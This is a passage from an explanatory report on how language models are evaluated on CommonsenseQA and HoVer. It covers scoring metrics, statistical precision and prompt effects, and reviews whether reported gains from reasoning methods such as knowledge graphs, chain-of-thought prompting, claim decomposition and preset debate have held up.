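Gu and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Zheng and colleagues, that found models sensitive to the order of the options, which shouldn't matter. Some models, especially weak ones, tend to prefer a particular letter.

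Suppose a model knows the answer to 70% of the questions and answers B to the rest. If the right answers to those remaining questions are spread evenly over five letters, it will score 76%, the same as if it guessed at random. It will score 70% if B is never right for them, and 82% if B is right for 40% of them. An even spread therefore keeps the preference for B from changing the overall score, although the model's answers to individual questions still depend on the order of the options.

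A more thorough test would ask each question five times, rotating the options so that each appears once in every position. Gu and colleagues considered this but decided that the small gain in reliability wasn't worth the extra computation. Song and Park moved the right answer to each position in turn. They report that this had little effect on how much the models' confidence varied from question to question, but that measure can't show how many answers changed. Inspect Evals has a "shuffle" setting for CommonsenseQA that is on by default, but the documentation doesn't specify whether the setting reorders the questions or the options.

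Worked examples in the prompt can introduce a similar bias if most of their answers have the same letter. The *OLMES* standard uses five examples per test, chosen by hand from the training questions to cover different letters. Gu and colleagues cite earlier findings that using more than five examples rarely helps.

They also reworded the prompt, replaced three of the five examples, or did both, with five models on three other multiple-choice tests. The average over the four versions was never more than 1.4 points from the original score. CommonsenseQA wasn't one of the three tests, but it would be surprising if its results were very different.

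Song and Park found a similarly small effect on CommonsenseQA itself. Adding the irrelevant text "(Score: 10/10)" to every question lowered their three models' average from 83.4% to 83.2%. The models gave only two unusable replies in 3,000, so format errors hardly affect a test that asks for a single letter. They could matter more when the prompt asks for reasoning first.

Prompts can have larger effects on HoVer. In *Navigating the Noisy Crowd*, Gong, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave two open models, Vicuna-13B and Mixtral-8x7B, the gold evidence for all 4,000 development claims. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered macro-F1 in five of the six comparisons (two models at three hop counts), by up to 2.8 points.

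A single phrase in the prompt made more difference. Their own method breaks a claim into parts and has the model check each one. A part such as "The coach was an employee of the Cleveland Browns" is hard to check without knowing which coach it means, so they tried putting "In the saying of" and the full claim before it. With Vicuna, this raised macro-F1 on four-hop claims from 55.7% to 63.4%, but lowered it on FEVEROUS claims from 89.4% to 82.5%.

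Gong and colleagues used the phrase for HoVer but not for FEVEROUS. They report results with and without it on the same claims they used for the main evaluation, so their headline scores may be slightly higher than the method would get on new claims.

### What counts as evidence

Depending on the paper, a model tested on HoVer may receive the gold sentences, whole gold articles, or gold articles mixed with distractors. In other papers, the system has to retrieve the evidence itself.

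Jiang and colleagues' results for BERT give the clearest comparison between gold and retrieved evidence. When BERT had trained on gold evidence, its accuracy fell by about 14 points if it judged claims from the search program's results instead of the gold evidence. When it had trained on the program's results, the drop was about half as large.

Comparing results from different papers can't isolate this effect. ProgramFC, the method that Pan and colleagues introduced for checking a claim in steps, appears in at least three later papers with these macro-F1 scores:

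| Where the scores appear | Language model | Evidence | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Shu | GPT-3.5 | retrieved | 71.0% | 51.0% | 52.9% |
| Pham and colleagues | Codex | retrieved | 70.3% | 63.4% | 57.7% |
| Gong and colleagues | Vicuna-13B | gold | 66.1% | 60.4% | 56.7% |
| Gong and colleagues | Mixtral-8x7B | gold | 60.0% | 61.8% | 59.8% |

The first row comes from *Explainable Claim Verification via Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang and Shu, 2023) and the second from *Verify-in-the-Graph* (Pham, Nguyen and Bui, 2025). Scores with gold evidence are no better overall than scores with retrieved evidence, even though gold evidence should make the task easier. This is presumably because the language models differ. Pham and colleagues sensibly mark the ProgramFC scores in their table as coming from a different set-up.

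A system's score can also depend on where it searches for evidence. Pham and colleagues note that HoVer is based on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles as they stood in October 2017. Wang and Shu's system takes the top result from a Google search, which may be closer to how a person would check a claim. But Google can find newer facts and facts from outside those sections, so a system that uses them could correctly accept a claim that HoVer labels NOT-SUPPORTED.

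### Accuracy or macro-F1

On a balanced set, accuracy and macro-F1 are nearly equal for a model that is about as good at accepting claims as at rejecting them. They differ when a model favours one label. Bernardelle and colleagues' results without evidence include a model of each kind. The last two columns below show the scores these models' rates would give on a set with equal numbers of each label.

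| Model | SUPPORTED claims right | NOT-SUPPORTED claims right | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 54% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29% | 88% | 58.5% | 54.5% |
| Always answers SUPPORTED | 100% | 0% | 50% | 33.3% |

The larger model is three points ahead by accuracy but one point behind by macro-F1. Both rankings are correct, but comparing one paper's macro-F1 with another's accuracy could show a difference of several points that comes only from the metrics.

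Neither metric checks the reasons for a label. Wang and Shu give the example of a claim that the 2012 SportAccord World Mind Games opened in July 2011. Their system found a source that gave the date as December 2011 and correctly answered NOT-SUPPORTED. It would get full credit for this answer, even though its written explanation gave the date as December 2012.

### HoVer without the verdict

In some recent papers, the HoVer score doesn't measure how well a model judges whether a claim is supported. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to improve prompts automatically. The method runs a program on a few examples, gives a language model feedback on what went wrong, and has the model rewrite the program's instructions.

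For HoVer, the program searches Wikipedia up to three times, summarising what it finds and using the summaries to write the next query. The feedback lists the gold articles it has found and those it has missed. The program never gives a verdict on the claim, and Agrawal and colleagues evaluate it on whether it retrieves all the gold articles.

A similar program in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025) returns key facts and the articles it retrieved, again without a verdict. HoVer is convenient for this kind of research because its gold articles make it easy to tell whether a search succeeded.

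*Multi-hop Question Answering* (2022), a survey of the field, distinguishes two common ways to score such a search. Paragraph exact match measures whether the system found all the gold paragraphs, and paragraph recall measures the share it found. A system that finds three of the four gold articles for every four-hop claim has a recall of 75% and an exact match of zero. A system that finds each article 85% of the time, independently, will find all four for only 52% of claims.

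The published *GEPA* scores fit the all-or-nothing version. The test set has 300 claims, and all 15 HoVer scores in the paper's main comparisons correspond to a whole number of claims. For example, 52.33% is 157 claims. If the metric gave partial credit for finding one or two of the three articles, some scores would almost certainly not correspond to a whole number of claims.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
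|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| GRPO, which changes the model's weights | 38.7% | not tested |
| MIPROv2 | 47.3% | 48.3% |
| GEPA | 52.3% | 51.7% |
| GEPA, also merging good prompts | 51.7% | 56.7% |

MIPROv2, a rival method from *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples.

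These scores measure how often a system finds the right Wikipedia articles. A program that picked articles at random would score close to zero, so 52% is a substantial achievement, though as a verdict score it would barely beat a coin toss. The best score in the table, 56.7%, is close to the 57.5% that Baleen got on the official leaderboard in 2021, but Baleen also had to find the right sentences and give the right label.

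Retrieval scores also depend on how many articles the search returns. A search that returns 100 articles is far more likely to include all the gold ones than a search that returns five, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how many were returned.

BERT's results with gold evidence suggest that better retrieval should help a system that also judges the claim. But the *GEPA* scores can't show how much, because a program could find every article and still misjudge every claim.

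### How much of a score is luck?

Every test is a sample of the questions its makers could have included, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the size of this variation:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. In about 95% of samples, the score will be within two standard errors of the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar items.

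| Test | Items | Score | Standard error | Range of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, development split | 1,221 | 90% | 0.9 points | 88% to 92% |
| CommonsenseQA, sample | 200 | 91% | 2.0 points | 87% to 95% |
| HoVer, development split | 4,000 | 70% | 0.7 points | 69% to 71% |
| HoVer, *GEPA* test set | 300 | 52.3% | 2.9 points | 47% to 58% |
| HoVer, sample | 200 | 70% | 3.2 points | 64% to 76% |
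| HoVer, sample | 100 | 70% | 4.6 points | 61% to 79% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. The formula applies to accuracy and other scores that count each item as right or wrong. Macro-F1 needs a different calculation, but the result is similar for a model that doesn't strongly favour one label.

Many HoVer results come from small samples because running a large language model several times per claim is expensive. Pham and colleagues used 200 claims for each hop count. Wang and Shu took 100 examples from each dataset, which could mean 100 HoVer claims in total, about 33 for each hop count.

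The number of claims tested affects how to interpret the ProgramFC table, where two papers report scores of 51.0% and 63.4% for three-hop claims. If the lower score comes from 100 claims, its standard error is about five points, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap. If it comes from 33 claims, the standard error is nearly nine points, and chance could easily explain the gap.

The standard error measures only how much a score would vary across other items made in the same way, which for CommonsenseQA means more questions from the same few writers. It doesn't account for wrong labels or the choice of prompt. Gu and colleagues use at most 1,000 questions from tests with more than 1,500, partly because they expect differences in prompt format to matter more than the extra precision.

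### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose one model answers 1,099 of the 1,221 CommonsenseQA development questions correctly (90%) and another answers 1,075 (88%). If these scores came from separate tests of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points, so the two-point lead could be due to chance.

But both models answered the same questions. Many of these are easy for both, and some have a bad gold label that both miss. Those questions make no difference to the comparison. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong matter:

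standard error of the difference ≈ √(b + c)/n

Here b is the number of questions only the first model got right, and c is the number only the second got right. If b is 54 and c is 30, the standard error is √84/1,221, or about 0.75 points. The same two-point lead is now 2.6 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. Pairing is especially useful for CommonsenseQA because strong models probably miss many of the same disputed questions.

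This calculation needs each model's answer to each question, but papers often report only the totals. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA succeeded on 15 more of the 300 HoVer claims than MIPROv2. That lead would be at least two standard errors if the two methods' results differed on 56 claims or fewer, but the totals don't show how many differed. GEPA's gain of 51 claims over the original prompts is convincing even without pairing.

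This can't make up for a very small sample. Wang and Shu report that their system beat the best alternative by a relative 7.37% on three-hop claims and 7.94% on four-hop claims, which is 3.8 and 4.4 points. Even with 100 claims at each hop count, that is a lead of about four claims. A four-claim lead would be two standard errors only if the two systems agreed on every other claim.

### Related claims count for less

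The formulas above assume that items are independent, but HoVer has nearly three claims per source question on average. If a model has learned a lot about *Shanghai Noon*, it may do well on every version of the claim about its director, so three versions provide less information than three unrelated claims.

Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same precision:

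effective sample size = n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of claims per family, and r is the correlation between a model's results on claims in the same family. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the model always gets a whole family right or wrong. With three claims per family and an r of 0.3, HoVer's 4,000 development claims would give as much information as 2,500 independent ones, and the standard error for a score of 70% would rise from 0.7 to 0.9 points. With an r of 1, the equivalent number would fall to 1,333 and the standard error would be about 1.3 points.

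The value of r depends on the model. For example, a model that accepts both a true claim and its altered version gets one right and the other wrong, which lowers r and could make it negative. It is safest to estimate the standard error by repeatedly drawing whole families at random and measuring how much the score varies. This matters mainly for large sets, because a random sample of 100 development claims would contain only two or three related pairs.

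### What a report needs to state

The Inspect Evals documentation probably gives the wrong sample count for CommonsenseQA. It lists 1,140 samples, the size of the official test split. The answers to that split aren't public, so anyone who gets an accuracy score is probably using the 1,221 development questions.

For someone else to compare a new score with a published one, the report needs to include these details:

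| Detail | CommonsenseQA | HoVer |
|---|---|---|
| Items | version, split and number of questions | split, number of claims at each hop count, and how the researchers chose them |
| Model | exact version, whether base or instruction-tuned, and any training on the dataset | the same |
| Prompt | full wording, and the number and source of worked examples | the same, including how a reply becomes a label |
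| Options or evidence | number and order of options, and any outside source such as ConceptNet | gold sentences, gold articles, added distractors, or a search, with the collection searched and the number of results |
| Scoring | letter or text, with any adjustment for length or probability | accuracy, macro-F1, HoVer score, or share of claims with every gold article found |
| Precision | standard error | standard error that allows for related claims |

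Researchers should also publish the model's answer to each item. Others could then make paired comparisons, recalculate the score with a different metric, or leave out items whose labels later turn out to be wrong.

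## Have conclusions about reasoning methods drawn from these benchmarks held up?

Researchers have used CommonsenseQA and HoVer to argue that models reason better when they consult a knowledge graph, write out their steps, split a claim into parts or debate with copies of themselves. Most of these methods raised scores in the original experiments, but closer tests have often found smaller gains or evidence against the proposed explanations for them.

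### Following paths through ConceptNet

KagNet and later systems supplement a language model with a piece of ConceptNet for each CommonsenseQA question. A program finds the concepts mentioned in the question and in one of the options, then collects the relations that connect them. A graph neural network summarizes this small graph by repeatedly updating the description of each concept using those of its neighbors. The system combines this summary with the language model's encoding of the option.

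Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, describe the usual assumption about such systems, which is that they base their answers on meaningful paths through the graph, as a person would. To test it, they trained two systems, RN and MHGRN, on the intact graph, froze their weights and then spoiled every edge (a relation between two concepts). They did this in five ways:

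- swapping relations between randomly chosen edges
- giving each edge the relation that a scoring program judged least likely, so that "child" and "classroom" would no longer have the relation AtLocation
- reconnecting concepts to ones that had not been their neighbors
- deleting all but ten edges
- training a program to pick implausible relations that would do the least harm to accuracy

Raman and colleagues found that they could change the graph extensively with little or no effect on accuracy. A system that followed meaningful paths should have become much less accurate. The last method is weak evidence by itself because it searched for harmless changes, but some of the simple methods also did little harm.

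One possible reason is that the systems barely used the graph. *GNN is a Counter?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested three such systems, KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN, with a pruning method that removes the weights a network can do without. All three kept their accuracy after losing almost all the weights that process the initial description of each concept. The graph networks therefore needed little information about whether a concept was a river or a bridge, although the language model still read those words in the question. The hardest weights to remove were those that processed the type of each relation and whether a concept came from the question or the answer.

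Wang and colleagues then built a much simpler program, Graph Soft Counter. It gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, based on the relation and the kinds of concept it joins. It sums these numbers across the graph and adds the total to the language model's score for the option. It has about 3,000 adjustable weights, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN's graph network. They also tried an even simpler version that counts how often each type of connection occurs and feeds the counts to a small network.

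| What RoBERTa had besides the question | Accuracy, in-house test set |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.7% |
| KagNet | 69.0% |
| RN | 69.1% |
| MHGRN | 71.1% |
| QA-GNN | 73.4% |
| Plain counts of connections | 74.1% |
| Graph Soft Counter | 74.5% |

Graph Soft Counter's lead over QA-GNN is about 13 of the 1,241 questions. On the official test it scored 76.2% against QA-GNN's 76.1%, a difference of about one question, so the safer conclusion is that counting edges matched the best graph network rather than beat it. A match is enough to undermine the original argument, because a score that can be earned by counting edges is not evidence of more complex reasoning.

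The counter's accuracy doesn't prove that QA-GNN only counts, because two programs can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Wang and colleagues note that their counter and the other graph systems tend to get the same questions right, but this comparison is noisy. Two training runs of the counter each scored about 74.5%, yet both were right on only 69% of the questions, so roughly one question in nine switched between right and wrong from one run to the next.

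Counting is also a good way to spot the worker-written distractor, which ConceptNet can reveal. This may explain part of the counter's gain of nearly six points over RoBERTa alone. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since the counter also raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 64.8% to 70.3% on OpenBookQA, an elementary science test whose answer options don't come from ConceptNet.

The graph helped these models on more than one test, but the evidence that they reasoned over it is weak. The best results came from using only the concepts that appear in the question and the option. Adding up to 256 others brought no gain, which is evidence against long chains of inference. A larger language model was also an alternative to the graph. UnifiedQA, about 30 times the size of the counter system, scored 79.1% on the official test.

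### Writing out the steps

Chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, has a model write intermediate steps before it answers. In 2023, Wang and Shu cited several papers in which it had improved results on arithmetic, commonsense questions and questions that require several facts.

Reasoning methods have little room to improve scores on CommonsenseQA, because its questions leave few steps to write out and the best systems already score close to the practical ceiling.

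GPT-3.5, a weaker model, has more room to improve. Fang and colleagues had it write out its reasoning on 300 CommonsenseQA questions, and it scored 74.7%. They don't report its score without written reasoning, so we can't tell from this result whether the reasoning helped. They did test a method that uses more reasoning, called self-consistency, in which the model writes seven separate chains of thought and the most common answer is chosen. This raised the score to 77.3%, a gain of eight questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same method raised the score from 75.7% to 81.7%.

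The ceiling accounts for some of the difference between these gains. If the most a model can reasonably score on CommonsenseQA is 90%, self-consistency closed about 17% of the remaining gap, compared with 25% on GSM8K. The kind of question may account for the rest. Arithmetic slips tend to differ between attempts, so a vote can correct them, but a model that answers that constant travel is exhausting rather than exhilarating will probably give the same answer all seven times. With samples this small, chance could also be responsible.

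HoVer allows a more direct comparison because Pan and colleagues tested InstructGPT on it closed-book, both with and without written reasoning steps. Their results are macro-F1 scores.

| Prompt | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 56.5% | 51.8% | 49.7% |
| With "let's think step by step" | 50.3% | 52.3% | 51.6% |
| With worked examples of reasoning | 57.2% | 53.7% | 51.8% |

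Pan and colleagues conclude that reasoning with worked examples scores an average of 2.7 points higher than direct prompting, and that this highlights the importance of step-by-step reasoning. But their scores, including one for FEVEROUS, give an average gain of only 1.4 points. The 2.7 appears to be a percentage increase, not a difference in points. Telling the model to think step by step without giving it worked examples lowered the average by more than two points. All the HoVer scores are close to chance, as expected if the model didn't know the facts, because reasoning can't supply a fact like the year a film came out.

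Evidence might make written reasoning steps more useful, but Gong and colleagues cite earlier work in which chain-of-thought prompting did not consistently improve claim checking. The case for written steps is therefore much weaker on both benchmarks than their reputation as measures of reasoning suggests. A better test on CommonsenseQA would run one model with and without the steps on questions whose labels people agree about, and compare its answers question by question.

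### Splitting a claim into parts

HoVer's claims seem well suited to a method that checks one part at a time. In ProgramFC, Pan and colleagues have Codex write a short program for each claim, using one function to answer a question, one to verify a simple statement and one to combine the results. To check that James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada, the program verifies that Cameron was born there, finds out who directed *Interstellar*, and then verifies that this director was born there too. FLAN-T5, a smaller Google model, answers the questions and verifies the statements.

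Pan and colleagues concluded that ProgramFC becomes more effective as claims need more hops. The most direct test of this is to compare it with the same model judging the whole claim at once (direct prompting). Gong and colleagues later made this comparison with two other models. They tested both ProgramFC and their own method, EACon, which summarises the evidence around keywords from the claim and then checks the claim's parts separately. The table shows how many points of macro-F1 each method gained or lost against direct prompting.

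| Method and model | Evidence | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramFC, FLAN-T5 | gold | +0.4 | +0.5 | +7.6 |
| ProgramFC, FLAN-T5 | retrieved | +0.3 | +0.4 | +3.7 |
| ProgramFC, Vicuna-13B | gold | +2.0 | −4.3 | −2.9 |
| ProgramFC, Mixtral-8x7B | gold | −7.9 | −2.3 | −2.3 |
| EACon, Vicuna-13B | gold | +4.5 | +1.8 | +3.8 |
| EACon, Mixtral-8x7B | gold | +5.3 | +5.4 | +5.7 |

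The FLAN-T5 rows give scores for one program per claim. Voting among five programs raised five of the six scores by another one to three points, but lowered the score for four-hop claims with retrieved evidence.

ProgramFC's original gain came almost entirely from four-hop claims, and it did not carry over to Vicuna and Mixtral. In five of the six comparisons with those models, ProgramFC did worse than asking the model directly about the claim. A likely reason is that Codex wrote the programs in the original version, while Vicuna and Mixtral had to write their own. Even the original comparison gave ProgramFC help from Codex that FLAN-T5 on its own did not have. When Codex judged four-hop claims directly with gold evidence, it scored 63.5%, only about two points below ProgramFC with a single program.

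EACon's gains are steadier, but they don't clearly grow with the number of hops, and they don't all come from splitting claims into parts. With Vicuna, splitting alone added 2.8, 1.0 and 2.9 points on two-, three- and four-hop claims. The prompt also repeated the full claim with each part. Without that repetition, EACon scored 55.7% on four-hop claims, below the 59.6% for direct prompting.

### Results that changed with the model

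Wang and Shu's method, FOLK, translates a claim into a logical formula whose parts must all be true. It turns each part into a question, looks up the answer with Google, and judges the formula from the results. Wang and Shu also concluded that their method is more effective on complex claims. However, their direct-prompting baseline had no evidence, so FOLK's lead over it combines the effects of splitting the claim and searching for evidence.

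A more careful experiment gave two rival prompting methods the questions and search results that FOLK had produced. FOLK scored 60.4% on four-hop claims, and the rivals scored 44.6% and 42.9%. This is some evidence that the formula helped the model use the search results, though the sample was small and all three methods split the claim into parts.

FOLK's advantage over ProgramFC has not survived a change of model. Pham and colleagues and *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* each ran both methods again.

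| Tested by | Model | ProgramFC, 3 hops | FOLK, 3 hops | ProgramFC, 4 hops | FOLK, 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Shu | GPT-3.5 | 51.0% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 60.4% |
| Pham and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 62.3% | 58.5% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* | DeepSeek-Coder | 60.3% | 61.3% | 56.4% | 54.9% |

The lead of more than seven points on four-hop claims became a small deficit in both later tests. The original test used at most 100 claims per hop count, so much of that lead may have been due to chance.

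*Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* goes further and argues that splitting a claim is itself harmful because it introduces irrelevant names and evidence. Its system keeps the claim whole. It searches for each name in the claim, has a model rewrite the results as a short relevant paragraph, and rechecks its verdict if the model's reported confidence is low. It scored 64.0% on three-hop claims and 61.0% on four-hop claims, ahead of four step-by-step methods, though FOLK and ProgramFC beat it on two-hop claims.

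The argument against splitting claims is weaker than those scores suggest. Without the rewriting step, the system fell to 60.3% on three-hop claims, about the same as ProgramFC, and to 57.5% on four-hop claims, one point ahead of it. Most of the system's advantage therefore seems to come from tidying the evidence, which a method that splits claims could also do, as EACon does.

### Finding the names a claim leaves out

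Splitting a claim is easier to justify when a system must search for its evidence, because the claim may not name the article needed to check it. Pan and colleagues found that searching step by step raised the share of gold paragraphs found in the top ten results on every dataset they tried, with the largest improvement, 37.1%, on four-hop claims. This agrees with the results for Baleen.

Pham and colleagues built their system, VeGraph, to address this problem. A model rewrites the claim as a set of short relations and puts a placeholder, such as X1, wherever the claim describes something without naming it. It then generates questions to identify each placeholder, trying another if one fails. Once it finds a name, it replaces the placeholder with that name everywhere and uses the name in later questions.

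With Llama 3 70B and 200 claims per hop count, VeGraph's macro-F1 was 69.7% for two hops, 66.1% for three and 58.6% for four. One run of ProgramFC on the same model scored 68.0%, 62.3% and 54.0%. VeGraph's four-hop lead amounts to about nine claims, which could be luck. The questioning has a much larger effect. VeGraph's four-hop score rose from 43.6% with no rounds of questioning to 54.8% with one and 58.6% with five.

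Part of that rise may come from fixing a weakness in VeGraph itself, which rejects any claim that still contains an unidentified placeholder. Pham and colleagues also don't report how Llama 3 performs when given the whole claim and ordinary search results, so the experiment can't show how much VeGraph improves on direct prompting.

They reviewed 50 of VeGraph's failures at each hop count, and Pan and colleagues reviewed 100 of ProgramFC's.

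| System | What went wrong | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramFC | The program was faulty | 29% | 38% | 77% |
| ProgramFC | The program was right but a step failed | 71% | 62% | 23% |
| VeGraph | The graph misrepresented the claim | 29% | 15% | 17% |
| VeGraph | It failed to identify something unnamed | 37% | 53% | 45% |
| VeGraph | It misjudged one of the parts | 34% | 32% | 38% |

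ProgramFC's failures on four-hop claims came mostly from bad plans. For example, one claim described Emery, a ghost town, as near a city close to the Ohio Turnpike. The program looked up which city is near Emery, then checked whether that city was near the one by the turnpike. VeGraph more often interpreted the claim correctly but failed to find a name. It could also fail at the last step. For a claim about where the American football player Eddie George earned his MBA, it correctly found Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, then wrongly classified the school as not private.

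These shares are rough. The VeGraph percentages are based on 50 failures, so they would all be even if each failure had been assigned one cause. Most are odd, so some failures may have been counted under more than one cause. Neither review has a category for wrong gold labels. If 5% to 10% of HoVer's labels are wrong and a system is right about 70% of the time, roughly a tenth to a fifth of its apparent failures would be correct answers.

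The conclusion that splitting a claim helps more as hops increase has not held up as a general rule. Splitting can help a model find evidence and can help a weak model do a hard task. Pan and colleagues found that a FLAN-T5 model with 80 million parameters, following programs written by Codex, did about as well on four-hop claims as a model 137 times larger that judged them directly. When the model is already given the evidence, the benefit depends on which model writes the plan and on how much of the original claim the split preserves.

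### Debating a preset answer

Fang and colleagues observed that a model asked to check its own work often repeats its mistake. They tested four existing methods with GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA and HoVer, and classed an error as overconfidence if the model gave the same wrong answer every time. For three of the methods, more than half of the errors were of this kind. For the fourth, self-consistency, they required six of the seven answers to match, and the share was about 40%.

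Wrong gold labels may explain some of the repeated answers that are marked wrong, since a good model will also repeat its answer when the label is wrong. If people would reject the gold label on 7% of CommonsenseQA questions, as Palta and colleagues' ratings and votes suggest, such questions could account for up to about three in ten of the errors under self-consistency.

Their remedy is to assign the answers in advance. For the question about gossip magazines, one copy of the model might have to defend "entertained" and another "get information", whatever the model itself would have chosen. The procedure then runs as follows:

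1. Each defender explains why its assigned answer is right.
2. A critic, also a copy of the model, tries to persuade each defender that the answer is wrong.
3. Each defender replies to its critic.
4. A judge, another copy, reads both exchanges and chooses an answer.

On HoVer, the two positions are that the claim is true and that it is false. On CommonsenseQA, the researchers have the model answer each question three times and take its most common answer as one position. They pick the other at random from the remaining four options.

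| Method, with GPT-3.5 | HoVer, 3 hops | HoVer, 4 hops | CommonsenseQA | Tokens per CommonsenseQA question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 61.1% | 58.9% | 74.7% | 103 |
| Self-reflection | 59.9% | 58.1% | 75.7% | 768 |
| Self-consistency | 63.4% | 60.4% | 77.3% | 723 |
| Debate without preset answers | 64.8% | 60.7% | 77.0% | 2,767 |
| Self-contrast | 63.6% | 61.8% | 76.3% | 2,099 |
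| Debate with preset answers | 67.6% | 63.6% | 79.3% | 2,468 |

The HoVer scores are macro-F1 and cover all 1,835 three-hop and 1,039 four-hop development claims. With that many claims, the gains of 6.5 and 4.8 points over a single chain of thought are convincing, but the leads of 2.8 and 1.8 points over the best competing method are less certain.

The CommonsenseQA result is much weaker. Preset debate answered six more of the 300 questions correctly than self-consistency did. In repeat tests with two open models, it led by four questions with Llama 2 7B and five with Llama 3 8B (77.0% against 75.3%). With Llama 3, self-contrast came within three questions of preset debate. Each of these leads could easily be due to chance. Preset debate also came first in every other main comparison, including tests of reading comprehension, mathematics and translation, and that consistency is harder to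 explain by chance. But the method's inventors ran all the comparisons, and the three CommonsenseQA results probably use the same 300 questions.

Choosing the second answer at random also limits what the method can achieve on CommonsenseQA. A single chain of thought got 224 of the 300 questions right. If the first position were right that often, a random second position would be right on about 19 of the other 76 questions, so a perfect judge choosing between the two would reach 243, or 81%. Preset debate got 238. Either the judge was nearly perfect, or the vote among three answers made the first position right more often than a single chain would be, or the judge sometimes chose an option that neither side had defended. In most cases the debate also sets the right answer against a random wrong one, which makes the judge's choice easy.

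The debate itself seems to help. When the judge saw only the defenders' opening explanations, accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell to 75.0%, about the same as with a single chain of thought, and macro-F1 on 300 three-hop HoVer claims fell from 68.2% to 60.3%. But adding more rounds of debate lowered accuracy, perhaps because the copies gradually returned to the answer the model had preferred from the start.

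An analysis of the HoVer debates found that defending the right answer gave a debater only a modest advantage. After one round, the debater defending the wrong answer had conceded on about 34% of claims, and the one defending the right answer on about 24%. When neither conceded, the judge was right twice as often as it was wrong. These figures imply a correct verdict a little over 60% of the time, in line with the HoVer scores.

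Preset debate uses more than three times as many tokens as self-consistency with seven chains of thought. Self-consistency could sample about 24 chains with that many tokens, but the researchers didn't test whether the extra votes would close the six-question gap.

These two benchmarks largely don't test whether the method cures hallucination. Fang and colleagues gave the model the evidence for each HoVer claim, so the gains there show that debate helped GPT-3.5 read evidence more carefully. That is useful, but it is different from stopping the model from inventing facts. Using a better model improves this kind of reading more than debate does. With the articles supplied, the leading agents of 2026 scored about 20 points higher on HoVer than GPT-3.5 did with preset debate, although the samples and metrics differ.
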